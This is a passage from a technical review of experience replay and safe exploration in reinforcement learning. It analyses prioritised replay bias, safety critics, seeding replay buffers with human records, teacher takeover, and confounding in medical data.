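Sampling some transitions more often than they occur biases the agent's value estimates. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1. If the rewarded transition makes up 10% of the training samples of that action, the estimate settles at 10.

Prioritised replay produces almost exactly this distortion by itself. When the estimate is $v$, the lucky transition has an error of $100 - v$ and each of the others has an error of $v$. With an exponent of 1, every error counts twice, once in the chance of selection and once in the size of the update. The upward and downward pulls balance when

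$$0.01\,(100 - v)^2 = 0.99\,v^2$$

which gives $v \approx 9.1$, about nine times the correct value.

Schaul and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. The algorithm multiplies each update by

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer, and then scales all the weights down so that none exceeds 1. With $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete. If the lucky transition is ten times over-represented, its updates count a tenth as much, and the estimate returns to 1.

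But complete correction also cancels any deliberate emphasis. In the table's last column, the hazard has a 22% chance of selection and a weight of 1 / (4 × 0.22) = 1.14, before scaling. The transition with the largest error has a 40% chance and a weight of 0.63. Multiplying chance by weight gives both an average contribution of 0.25, the same as under uniform sampling. Prioritised replay still makes many small updates from a surprising transition where uniform sampling makes a few large ones, which can help a neural network because large steps are disruptive.

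For Atari, Schaul and colleagues started $\beta$ at 0.4 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, reasoning that bias matters most when the estimates are close to their final values. An engineer who wants the agent to keep overweighting a hazard would want $\beta$ to stay below 1, because raising it to 1 removes the emphasis just before anyone uses the agent.

In the delivery cart example, with an exponent of 1 and no bias correction, the cart prefers to slow down once crashes make up about 5.6% of the stored fast crossings, compared with 20% under uniform sampling. When the cart is undecided, a crash has a TD error of 10.3 and a safe crossing has one of 2.5, so the algorithm draws each crash about four times as often as each safe crossing. In a shared buffer where crashes are only 0.5% of fast crossings, the bias lowers the estimated value of crossing fast from 2.9 to about 2.2. The cart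 still prefers to cross fast, because slowing down is worth 0.5.

### What a TD error leaves out

A TD error measures how surprising a record is, but not whether it is true, whether it is relevant to the agent's task, or whether anyone could get hurt.

A flooded underpass that wrecks the cart every time might produce a first TD error of 11.8. If each update removes a tenth of the error, about 0.1 is left after 45 updates, and the algorithm turns to other transitions. This is sensible in a table of values, because updates to other states leave the underpass's value unchanged. In a neural network, those updates can push the value up again, and the stored priority would not reflect the new error, because the algorithm refreshes a priority only when it draws the transition. In a buffer of a million transitions with an average priority of 1, a batch of 32 would include this transition about once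 in 312,500 batches, compared with once in 31,250 under uniform sampling.

When crossing fast causes a crash only some of the time, its estimated value lies between the value of a safe crossing and that of a crash, so the crash keeps a large TD error however long the cart trains. If someone records a safe crossing as a crash, that false record has an equally large TD error and gets the same priority as a real crash.

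Schaul and colleagues recognised the general problem of what they called unlearnable transitions. They considered, as one alternative, scoring a transition by how much its error had changed since the last replay. That would stop the agent from endlessly replaying a false record, but it would also drop the genuine rare crash for the same reason. In preliminary experiments this score did no better than the plain TD error, though they noted that their test environments contained little randomness.

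Two other details matter more for safety than they did for Atari. Schaul and colleagues clipped both rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, so a scratched wheel and a wrecked cart can get equal priority. They also tried giving good surprises higher priority than bad ones of the same size, on the theory that they are more informative, but the results were inconclusive. In a safety-critical task, this rule would favour lucky escapes over accidents.

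There is also evidence that error-based sampling can find rare cases without being told which ones are rare. Schaul and colleagues took a standard set of handwritten digits and removed 99% of the training examples for five of the ten digits. A network that sampled examples by their last error, with no importance weights, performed nearly as well as one whose designers knew about the imbalance and multiplied the errors on the rare digits by 100. Error-based sampling should help an agent learn about a rare hazard in the same way, as long as the records of the hazard are correct and consistent and the network has not yet learned them.

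### Does it still help?

On 57 Atari games, prioritised replay raised the median score of a strong agent from 111% to 128%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%. The agent also learned about twice as fast. Later results were less consistent. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) examines why through a series of small experiments.

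Most of the experiments used a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end, which should suit prioritised replay because value has to spread backwards from one transition. The first task was to estimate the value of each state under random movement. With a table of values, every form of prioritised replay learned faster than uniform sampling. With a neural network, a simple version that sampled in proportion to the TD error, without correction, got worse before it got better. Panahi and colleagues think it drew the rewarded transition so often that the network raised its estimates for nearby states as well. Those overestimates created new errors, which led to more sampling of the same states. Updating the older copy of the network less often reduced the problem but also slowed the spread of value.

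When the agent had to choose its own actions in the same chain, the advantage disappeared. With a table, uniform sampling did at least as well as the three prioritised versions. With a neural network, 50 runs per method were too few to tell the methods apart. On four slightly harder tasks, with 100 runs each, no prioritised version improved on uniform sampling. Panahi and colleagues also tried recalculating all the priorities every ten steps, which removes most of the staleness in the underpass example. This helped a little with a table and made no clear difference with a network.

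Panahi and colleagues' own variant replaces the TD error of a single transition with a learned estimate of the average error for that state and action. In the rare-reward example, the average error at the correct value of 1 is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so the agent no longer replays the rewarded transition extra often. This variant handled noisy rewards better than the simple version. One of the four harder tasks was a grid with a cliff, where a fall brings a large penalty. The performance of agents with uniform replay sometimes collapsed on this task even late in training, while agents using average errors looked much steadier. This is the study's closest result to a safety finding, but the measure was reward, and Panahi and colleagues did not report how often the agents fell.

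An average error of zero also means that a rare accident gets no special attention once the agent has estimated the average correctly. This is correct for an agent that maximises average reward, but anyone who wants more caution than the average justifies has to add it from outside the agent.

### Sorting transitions by the rule that explains them

Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2021), in *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*, added human knowledge through labels. A program that contains the traffic rules checks each of the agent's transitions and labels it with the reason for its reward, such as breaking the speed limit for a certain type of vehicle and road. The buffer keeps a separate cluster for each reason, and a transition with several reasons goes into the smallest of the matching clusters.

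The algorithm first draws a cluster, then a transition within it. The chance of drawing a cluster depends on the sum of its transitions' priorities. With an exponent of 1, the two draws together give every transition the same probability as ordinary prioritised replay, so the main change is in what the buffer keeps. When the buffer is full, the algorithm deletes old transitions only from clusters above a guaranteed minimum size. If a buffer of 100,000 transitions is divided equally among 20 clusters, it keeps 5,000 examples for a rule that rarely applies. Importance weights do not undo this protection, since they correct only for how the algorithm samples the buffer's contents.

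Sovrano and colleagues built nine driving tasks from three environments and three sets of rules. The easy rules involve three properties of roads and vehicles, and the hard ones 15. In GridDrive, the agent moves between the cells of a grid and chooses a speed. In GraphDrive, it steers and accelerates along roads, and in one version it gets a reward only when it reaches a new junction. If the agent breaks a speed rule, it loses 1 point and the attempt ends. The table shows the median reward for clusters based on both the rule and whether the agent was doing better or worse than its recent average.

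| Task | Rules | Prioritised replay | With clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridDrive | Easy | 17.1 | 14.7 |
| | Medium | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| | Hard | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| GraphDrive, frequent rewards | Easy | 65.9 | 141.1 |
| | Medium | 65.8 | 111.4 |
| | Hard | 26.9 | 32.6 |
| GraphDrive, rare rewards | Easy | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| | Medium | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| | Hard | 1.2 | −0.1 |

These results are for a deep Q-network on the grid and soft actor-critic, another off-policy algorithm, on the roads. Sovrano and colleagues count the last row as a failure for every method. In their text, they report gains of 57% and 81% for the two harder grid tasks, but their table implies 45% and 58%. With a third algorithm, the agent learned nothing from ordinary prioritised replay under the hard rules with frequent rewards, but scored 20.7 when the clusters used only the rules.

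Giving every cluster the same chance of selection did worse, scoring 0.95 on the hardest grid task, less than half the score of ordinary prioritised replay. Sovrano and colleagues also warn that an agent can spend too much of its training on penalties if more clusters represent penalties than successes. An accident register sorted by cause would create this imbalance, with dozens of clusters for different crashes and perhaps one for arriving safely.

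None of these figures measures how often the agent broke rules. A violation ends the attempt, so an agent with a high score probably drives legally for longer, but in six of the nine tasks driving faster also raises the score. The transitions came from the agent's own driving, so it had to break each rule before the buffer could store an example of that violation. Human transitions could supply those examples in advance, if they contained enough detail for the program to label them.

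### Replaying the worst outcomes on purpose

Importance weights treat a distorted sample as an error to correct. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, choose the distortion so that the agent becomes cautious. At each step, their algorithm either acts in the environment or, with probability $v$, replays a stored transition. Leaving out a factor that divides the probability among possible next states, the chance of replaying an outcome with reward $r$ is proportional to

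$$\mathrm{Var}[r(s,a)]\cdot\frac{e^{-kr}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-kr'}}$$

The first term favours actions whose rewards vary a lot. The second favours the worst reward seen for that action. With $k = 5$, as in the experiments, it selects the worst reward almost every time if the rewards are far apart. Q-learning then finds the best policy for a world in which risky actions go wrong more often than they really do.

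Suppose an action ends the task and pays 100 with probability 0.6 or −100 with probability 0.4. Its average is 20. If it accounts for nearly all the variance in the task and $v$ is 0.5, half of its updates use real outcomes and half use −100, so its value falls to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40. The agent now prefers any alternative worth more than −40. Szlak and Shamir prove this in general. For an action that ends the task, their condition for switching to a safer one is that the difference in ordinary value between the two is less than

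$$v\,(R - r_{\min})$$

where $R$ is the risky action's average reward and $r_{\min}$ its worst. For actions with later consequences, the condition has further terms for what happens next. If an action's rewards vary a lot but the worst of them is still good, the agent has no reason to switch.

The proof that learning converges assumes that the replay probabilities converge and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Like the classical proof for Q-learning, it also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action and stores its values in a table, so it does not cover neural networks.

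Szlak and Shamir tested the method in two small grids. In one, the shortest route to the goal crosses cells that give a reward of 100 or −100 at random. In the other, it runs along a cliff edge, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning took the risky route in both grids, while those trained with Szlak and Shamir's method took a longer, safer one. An older method that gives more weight to bad surprises than to good ones found the safe route only in the first grid, and a worst-case method found it only in the second.

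The evidence for the safety of the final policies consists of drawings of the routes, with no count of falls. Falls during training must have been common, because the agent had no outside knowledge and had to keep trying every action. Human accident records might replace some of those falls, but the formula handles such data poorly in two ways. If the records for an action contain only identical crashes, the variance is zero, so the algorithm never replays them until the agent adds a different outcome. The second term also ignores how often each reward occurred, so once an action's rewards vary, one mistyped penalty of −1,000 would fill nearly all of that action's replays.

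### Progress, uncertainty and rarity

Three studies from 2026 use other ways to find useful transitions. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to rate short clips of the agent's behaviour. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) stores a second copy of some transitions that the agent is uncertain about. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) favours transitions that differ from the rest of the buffer. Their main results are about success or reward, and none of the studies reports accidents or broken rules.

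| Test | Comparison method without priorities | TD-error priorities | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a key and opening a door, largest grid | 24% | 48% | 92% (vision-language model) |
| Robot arm, hardest of three tasks | 36% | 53% | 89% (vision-language model) |
| Balancing a pole, average score | 261 | 19 | 294 (uncertainty) |
| Reaching the goal from rarely visited rooms | 88% | 89% | 99% (diversity) |
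| Pushing a disk around an obstacle | 49% | 51% | 69% (diversity) |

The vision-language model's score addresses a weakness of the TD error. Picking up a key earns no reward, so it produces little TD error until value has spread back from the goal, but a model trained on images and text can recognise it as progress from the start. Sharony and colleagues multiply the model's rating by the TD error, sample up to half of each batch according to the product, and draw the rest uniformly. The agent failed without the uniform samples. The model has about a billion parameters, rates each clip once and slows each training step by roughly 12%.

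Sharony and colleagues tested whether the ratings depended on what the model recognised by changing the pictures it saw but not the task. Swapping the images so that traps looked like goals slowed learning and made it less reliable. Replacing objects with random patterns reduced performance to that of ordinary prioritised replay.

The rating is meant to find behaviour consistent with success, so it is poorly suited to finding accidents. For example, a crash with a TD error of 10 and a rating of 0.1 would get a priority of 1.0, while a routine clip with an error of 2 and a rating of 0.9 would get 1.8. Changing the prompt to rate danger might reverse the order, but only if the danger is visible. Sharony and colleagues exclude tasks whose state has no visual form, such as many biological systems, so their method would not cover a falling glucose level.

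Uncertainty seems better suited to safety, because it can be used to separate what the agent has not learned yet from what is random. Rajakrishnan and colleagues estimate the part that further training can reduce. If it exceeds a threshold, their algorithm stores the transition twice, so the number of duplicates should fall as the agent learns. Their method had the highest average score on four of five simplified Atari games. On Seaquest, for example, it scored 28.3, and the next best method scored 19.9. The pole-balancing gain in the table is small compared with the variation between runs. TD-error priorities scored poorly in that test, but the variant tested was adapted to the paper's type of network, so the result is weaker evidence about the original method.

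However, Rajakrishnan and colleagues chose to have the algorithm duplicate only transitions with a reward above zero. It therefore never duplicates a crash, however uncertain the agent is about it. Nor does it duplicate the correct decision to suspend insulin at a glucose of 65 in the earlier example, because the immediate reward is negative. The condition would be easy to remove, but the published scores do not show how the method performs without it.

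Saxena and Scheinker's score ignores rewards and value estimates. The simplest version uses the measurement with the most extreme outliers and scores each transition by its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations and squared. A variant samples uniformly from the transitions with the top tenth of scores. At least half of each batch comes from the selected transitions, and the rest is sampled uniformly. A rare hazard keeps its score after the agent has learned it, whereas its TD error would fade. Saxena and Scheinker also dropped the importance weights because they found that full correction made training match uniform sampling, as it does in the four-transition example.

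The method works only if the rare cases are numerically unusual. Saxena and Scheinker calculate that, with half the batch drawn by the score, a rare group that lies $\Delta$ away from the common one can become at most

$$1 + \frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2}$$

times as frequent in a batch, where $s$ is the spread within each group. At five times the spread, this is 13.5. At one times the spread, it is only 1.5, no matter how rare or dangerous the group is. A mistyped glucose reading of 6,500 would score higher than any real emergency.

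The disk-pushing test shows the same limit in practice. In 35 of 985 recorded attempts, the goal lay behind an obstacle and the robot arm had to push the disk around it. No single measurement was unusual in these attempts. Scoring transitions one by one gave success rates of 38% to 51%, compared with 49% for uniform sampling. The rate rose to 69% only when the researchers scored stretches of 24 transitions and described each stretch by the goal's position relative to the disk. A sampler with the rare attempts already labelled reached 74%.

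The score needed no labels, but people had to know which relationship to measure. Likewise, the score could pick out a glucose of 68 soon after a large insulin dose only if someone had already included active insulin in the description.

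## Does seeding make an agent safer while it learns?

An agent's final score may not reflect the accidents it had while learning. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) compared several ways of learning to hover a simulated helicopter. Over 5,000 flights, a method that had won a competition on the same task averaged about −14,300 points per flight, and the paper's own method averaged about −15,100. An engineer choosing by score alone would pick the competition winner, even though it crashed significantly more often.

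Crash counts can also mislead. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk past an obstacle. With the standard algorithm PPO, the robot had few collisions at first because it had not yet learned to walk as far as the obstacle, but later the count rose suddenly. An agent can avoid accidents by doing nothing, so a claim about safe learning needs both the crash count and a measure of task performance.

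### How a safety critic learns

Records of dangerous transitions can be used to train a safety critic, a second value function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. Each transition in the buffer has an extra label $c$, which is 1 if the next state is a failure and 0 if not. The critic's target is $c + \gamma\,Q_C(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take next. A failure ends the episode, so its target is 1.

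Suppose the delivery cart is about to drive into a flooded underpass. The estimate for driving in rises to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate for the step before rises to 0.99 if the policy would always drive on, or to about 0.5 if it would drive on half the time. The increase spreads backwards from the failure in the same way that a reward spreads backwards from a success.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* adds a term that makes the critic err on the side of caution. The term raises the estimates of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers those of actions already in the buffer. For a table of values, minimising the combined loss gives

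$$Q_C(s,a) = \text{target} + k\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy takes the action, $\beta$ is the action's share of the recorded actions in that state, and $k$, set to 0.5 in the study, controls the strength of the caution. If the cart's policy crosses fast 30% of the time but only 20% of the recorded crossings were fast, the estimated risk is 0.25 above its target for crossing fast and 0.06 below its target for slowing down. The critic therefore rates an action as more dangerous when the policy takes it more often than it appears in the data.

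Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it only if the estimated risk is below a threshold:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V}_C)$$

$\chi$ is the failure rate the designer allows, and $\hat{V}_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. If the allowed rate is 3% and the last round's was 1%, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the last round's rate was 5%, the threshold is negative, and no true probability can be that low. The agent draws up to 100 actions and, if none meets the threshold, executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The policy update also penalizes estimated risk, so the policy should gradually stop proposing dangerous actions.

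The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks, such as pushing a block across a table without toppling it. Failures during training fell by up to half compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, and the reward was at least as good. Two of the earlier methods also ended with failure rates near zero, so testing only the finished policies would have missed most of the difference.

The agent with the new critic still failed, even when the allowed rate was zero. Its failure rate typically took about 500 episodes of 500 steps to drop below the allowed rate, because the critic's early estimates were poor. The environment signals only failures, so without outside data the critic can't learn to predict failures until the agent has had some.

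The study also proves an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update. With the study's settings, the limit is about

$$\chi + \zeta + 1400\,\epsilon_C - 100\,\Delta$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state, and $\Delta$ measures how much the critic overestimates risk. A change in risk of 0.001 in a single state therefore adds 1.4 to the limit, but a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The critic would have to overestimate risk by 0.014 to cancel this increase, and much larger overestimates would leave the agent with no action it could accept. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem.

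### A thousand marked transitions

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, the researchers repeated one of their five tasks, steering a car through a maze with traps, after placing 1,000 transitions in every method's buffer. Each transition was marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. Failures during training fell for all the methods, and especially clearly for the one with the conservative critic. The researchers attribute this to that method's suitability for recorded data. The study plots the failure rates but doesn't give numbers, so the size of the benefit is hard to compare with other work.

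A thousand transitions are two episodes' worth of driving. After 500 episodes they would make up 0.4% of a shared buffer that kept everything, so they must have helped mostly at the start, when the critic had been trained on few of the agent's own failures. An unseeded agent is also most dangerous at that stage.

The human marks included earlier signs of danger than the agent's own experience did. In the ordinary task, the car has a health counter that starts at 25 and loses a point for each step in a trap, and the environment reports a failure only when the counter reaches zero. The people who marked the data flagged every step inside a trap, up to 24 steps before the car would have failed. In a separate test, the researchers penalised the agents at every such step, which they describe as a strictly easier problem. Part of the benefit of seeding may therefore come from the earlier warning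 and not from the extra transitions. This is good news for engineers, since recognising a dangerous situation is often easier than waiting for the accident it leads to.

### Why good examples hide the danger

Suppose a hospital seeds the buffer with 10,000 transitions from careful nurses, and none of their patients came to harm, so every $c$ is 0. If the safety critic initially estimates zero for every action, every target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, and so is every error. The critic fits the data perfectly and predicts that nothing is dangerous. More records of the same kind wouldn't change its estimates.

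The conservative term helps a little, because it raises the estimated risk of actions that the nurses rarely took. But if the policy is equally likely to choose two unfamiliar doses, one harmless and one lethal, the term raises both estimates by the same amount. The agent can tell the doses apart only with an example of harm or a label from someone who knows which one is lethal.

García and Fernández tested a rival method that ran into this problem, starting it with the same library of safe behaviour that their own method used. The rival method learns the probability of ending in a failure and weighs that risk against the reward. The better its starting policy avoids failure, the longer it takes to learn that probability. In the helicopter task, it still took about 3,000 flights to learn its risk function, and the number of crashes fell considerably only after that. In a pole-balancing task,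 it needed about 6,000 attempts. In a business simulation, too few companies went bankrupt for it to learn the risk function at all.

Some designs deliberately collect failures before the real task begins. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* describes one, SQRL, in which the agent visits both safe and unsafe states during pre-training to train its safety critic. Another design, SAVED, gets good behaviour from human demonstrations but relies on a separate function, supplied by a person, to determine whether a state is safe.

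Xu and colleagues went furthest in collecting failures. They had people label dangerous states, which took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the walking robot. At roughly a tenth of a second per label, three hours is about 108,000 labels. To get enough dangerous examples in that time, they hid the penalty for collisions so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid them, and they sometimes started it right next to the obstacle. Nobody could do this with a real car. They suggest reducing the labelling by using historical logs that contain catastrophes, which would make accident records valuable here even though incident reports usually have gaps.

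### A separate buffer for unsafe transitions

An agent can forget what it learned from a few unsafe examples as its neural network keeps training on safe experience. Xu and colleagues found that an agent trained with their standard algorithm kept having accidents even after its reward had stopped improving, and they think forgetting was the cause.

Their remedy was to divide the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts and draw equally from each. A batch of 512 then contains 256 unsafe transitions, whereas a uniform batch would contain about five if only 1% of all experience were unsafe. They then corrected for the oversampling with importance weights, which cancel the added emphasis, as in prioritised replay. The split still provides a steadier supply of unsafe transitions, so every batch contains many different failures. It also protects old failures if the unsafe part has its own storage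 limit.

The separate buffer was one part of MBHI, a larger system that can also block the agent's action at any step.

1. The program uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the current policy would take the agent over the next few steps.
2. Four neural networks, trained on the human labels, estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each predicted step.
3. If the highest average estimate reaches a threshold of 0.96, or 0.99 for the walking robot, a planner replaces the agent's action.
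4. The planner looks for actions with a high predicted reward whose outcomes lie far from the stored unsafe transitions.

HIRL, an earlier human-intervention method, reliably prevented accidents only in a task where a puck can stop at once. In another version of the task, the puck has a top speed of 0.025 and can slow down by at most 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. A system that checks only the next step notices the obstacle too late. MBHI came close to zero accidents in both puck tasks.

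Xu and colleagues gave HIRL the same divided buffer, danger-predicting networks and planner as MBHI, so the divided buffer can't explain why MBHI did better. They credit the buffer for HIRL having fewer accidents than the standard algorithm, but HIRL also blocked dangerous actions and penalised the agent for proposing them. None of their tests removes only the buffer, so its own effect on safety is unknown.

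Xu and colleagues also tested a blocker on an agent that receives no penalty for danger. In the puck tasks, reaching the target earns 100 points and a collision loses 100. An agent that knew nothing about the obstacle would hit it in about a quarter of the attempts and average 50 points. The protected agent averaged more than 50, but its results were unstable and it never found the best policy. The researchers explain that it had learned about collisions only because the blocker sometimes failed to prevent them.

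The same problem can affect any buffer that stores the results of a takeover. If a supervisor always stops the cart in front of the flooded underpass, every transition ends safely and gets a $c$ of 0. The safety critic then learns that approaching the underpass is harmless, which is true only while the supervisor is there. To prevent this, the engineer has to mark the blocked action or the state before it as unsafe, even though no accident followed.

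Storing the actions that got the agent out of danger can also help. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) describes a separate safety buffer for these recovery actions. The program groups the stored situations by similarity and, when the agent meets a similar danger, looks up the best recovery action. This is meant to reduce the high failure rate early in training. Because the agent uses the buffer to choose actions directly, even an on-policy algorithm can benefit from it. However, the buffer can't help with a danger until the agent has escaped from a similar one.

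### Starting from a safe teacher

García and Fernández's method needs no examples of failure because it treats any unfamiliar state as risky. It keeps a library of cases, each containing a state, an action and a value. When the agent reaches a new state, the program measures the distance to the nearest stored state. The risk is 0 if that distance is within a set limit and 1 if it is beyond the limit.

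In the helicopter task, a state consists of 12 numbers and the limit was 0.3. A difference of 0.3 in one number alone reaches that limit, and so does a difference of 0.087 in each of the twelve. The formula treats the numbers equally, although a small error in one may matter far more than the same error in another.

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent copies a teacher, which in these experiments was an automatic controller that flew safely but not very well. When the agent is in a familiar state, it uses the action from the nearest case in its library. Otherwise the teacher acts, and the program adds the teacher's action to the library. In the second stage, the program makes small random changes to the actions in familiar states to look for better ones, and the teacher still takes over whenever the agent strays too far from those states.

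How the library was built made a large difference to safety. When García and Fernández stored everything the teacher did in 100 flights, they had 600,000 cases, and an agent that followed them crashed the helicopter continually. Small copying errors added up and carried it into states the teacher had never visited. The library from the first stage was limited to 49,735 cases, but an agent using it flew without crashing because the teacher had supplied actions for the states the agent itself got into. This result is a reason for caution about seeding a buffer with a long log of expert behaviour, even though the agent here copied its cases directly and did not learn values from them.

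| Helicopter agent | Average score per flight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −78,000 | None |
| Copy of the teacher | −85,100 | None |
| Copy with moderate random changes | −36,000 | None |
| Copy with larger random changes | −15,100 | A few |
| Competition winner | −14,300 | Significantly more |

With moderate changes, the agent more than halved the teacher's penalty and never crashed in ten runs of 5,000 flights each. If the flights were independent, 50,000 without a crash would put the crash rate below about one in 17,000. But most of the possible improvement required larger changes, and those caused crashes.

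In a car-parking task, the car never hit anything with moderate changes, but its score barely improved. With larger changes, it averaged about 6.1 points per attempt, against 4.75 for the teacher, but collided an average of 78.8 times in 500 attempts, or nearly one collision for every six attempts.

In the business test, the agent ran a simulated company against five programmed competitors. In each of 52 rounds, it saw 12 figures, such as material costs, and set ten others, such as the selling price and the advertising budget. The company went bankrupt if its losses exceeded 10% of its net assets. Small and moderate changes caused no bankruptcies but brought little profit, while larger ones gave the best profit of any method but caused a few bankruptcies. Simply storing every one of the teacher's decisions worked in this test, although it had failed in the helicopter test.

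García and Fernández also varied the starting library while keeping the size of the random changes the same. A library that occasionally crashed the helicopter led to more crashes during training than the safe one, although the agent eventually learned to fly about as well. Comparing only final scores would miss this harm. A library that crashed in nearly every flight led to many crashes and a worse final policy. Only the starting cases differed, so the extra crashes must come from their quality.

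The library protects the agent only while the environment behaves as it did when the cases were added. In the parking task, a library that had never caused a collision caused them continually after the researchers tripled the random steering error, even though they added no exploratory changes.

The method also learns nothing from its accidents. It updates the library only after attempts that score within 5% of the best so far, and it changes a stored action only if the TD error is positive, meaning the result was better than expected. García and Fernández acknowledge that this rule is risk-seeking. An action that avoids a crash by luck can enter the library as a better way of flying, and if the same action later causes a crash, the method discards that experience.

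### When somebody else takes over

The teacher in these experiments both supplied cases and took control in unfamiliar states, and the results don't show how much each contributed. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) shows more clearly what taking control can do by itself. The agent first trains a safety policy only to keep it out of danger. It then learns the task with a second policy, starting from an empty replay buffer, and the safety policy takes control when the estimated danger crosses a threshold.

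The number of mistakes depended heavily on how well the first stage had gone. The agent made no mistakes in three training runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst one. In a pole-balancing task, the safety policy was in control during every failure. The program had detected the danger but switched to it too late. Just before a mistake, the networks' estimates of the danger differed widely, which suggests that the safety policy had trained very little on such situations. One remedy the researchers propose is to keep training the policy while the agent explores.

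Recorded data could make a learning agent safer without entering its replay buffer. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy, which can come from recorded data or a simulator. The agent uses a probabilistic model of its environment to explore optimistically but returns to the cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction calls for it. The researchers prove that the method is safe throughout learning and report tests on simulated benchmarks and real hardware. When recorded data are used, they protect the agent by supplying the fallback policy, so the result isn't evidence that replaying them would make an agent safer.

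In driving, the fallback can be a person, and people get tired and distracted. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore combine a human supervisor with a model from traffic science that also supplies an action. When the human intervenes, the program estimates the value of both actions and executes the one with the higher estimate. They argue that the resulting policy will do at least as well as the traffic model alone, even if the human's driving gets worse. They also report better safety than earlier methods across various driving scenarios.

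That guarantee depends on the value estimates. Suppose a distracted supervisor steers towards the next lane, an action with a true value of 4.1, while the traffic model's action is worth 4.6. The program should choose the model's action, but if the network overestimates the supervisor's action by 0.6, to 4.7, the program chooses the supervisor's action. Huang and colleagues use several networks together to make the estimates more reliable, which should make such mistakes rarer.

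Corrections by a supervisor have an advantage over demonstrations recorded beforehand because they come from situations the agent actually gets into, which is why the smaller helicopter library was better than the larger one. But if a system both carries out the corrections and stores them, a fall in accidents can come from the supervisor braking in time or from the stored corrections, which may prevent later accidents.

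### Which part prevented the accident?

When an agent has both a seeded buffer and a filter that blocks dangerous actions, measuring the effect of each requires training the agent in four ways: with neither measure, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose it crashes 100 times in training with neither, 20 times with the filter alone, and five times with both. Adding seeding to the filter would then have prevented 15 crashes. But if the agent crashed 25 times with seeding alone, seeding would have prevented 75 crashes without the filter.

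| Study | Recorded experience | Other protection | What the results can attribute to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* | 1,000 marked transitions | The critic rejects risky actions | Fewer failures with the marks than without them |
| Xu and colleagues | Unsafe transitions in their own buffer | Blocked actions and penalties | Nothing separately |
| García and Fernández | A safe teacher's cases | The teacher acts in unfamiliar states | More crashes from worse cases |
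| *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* | None at the start of the task | A pre-trained safety policy | Nothing, since nobody seeded the buffer |

Only the car-navigation test comes close to the full comparison, because it also included a seeded agent with no safety critic. That agent had fewer failures too, so the marks seem to have some effect without a filter. But it used an on-policy algorithm, which normally can't learn much from other agents' transitions, so it is less clear how the marks helped. The result comes from one simulated maze with four training runs per method. The crash counts from García and Fernández and from Xu and colleagues also come only from simulation.

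A hospital or a car maker could not run the two versions that have no filter. It could use the same filter in both remaining versions and count how many actions the filter blocks. If the filter blocks 400 actions from the unseeded agent and 150 from the seeded one, the data have made the agent propose fewer dangerous actions, even if neither agent has had an accident. The engineer would have to train the filter on separate data and leave it unchanged, because a filter that learned from the seeded transitions would block different actions from one that hadn't. The counts would still leave out any dangerous actions that the filter can't recognise.

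## How can one tell which knowledge is relevant and safe to inject?

Human transitions make an agent safer only if they match the situations it will face and lead it to learn the right behavior. Expert skill doesn't guarantee either. An agent trained on accurate records of good decisions by excellent doctors can still learn to withhold a treatment that saves lives.

### When the doctor saw more than the agent

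Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with the same infection, 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Doctors treat most of the severely ill patients and few of the others.

| Patients | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. Yet 33% of treated patients die, compared with only 18% of untreated patients, because doctors mainly treated those who were already more likely to die. This is confounding, because severity affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

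If the agent's state includes severity, the agent compares treated and untreated patients of equal severity and learns to treat everyone. If the records omit severity, all 200 patients are in the same state. With a reward of 1 for survival, Q-learning then gives treatment a value of 0.67 and no treatment a value of 0.82, so the agent never treats. It predicts that 18% of patients will die under this policy, but 30% would. The death rate is 25.5% under the doctors and would be 22.5% if they treated everyone.

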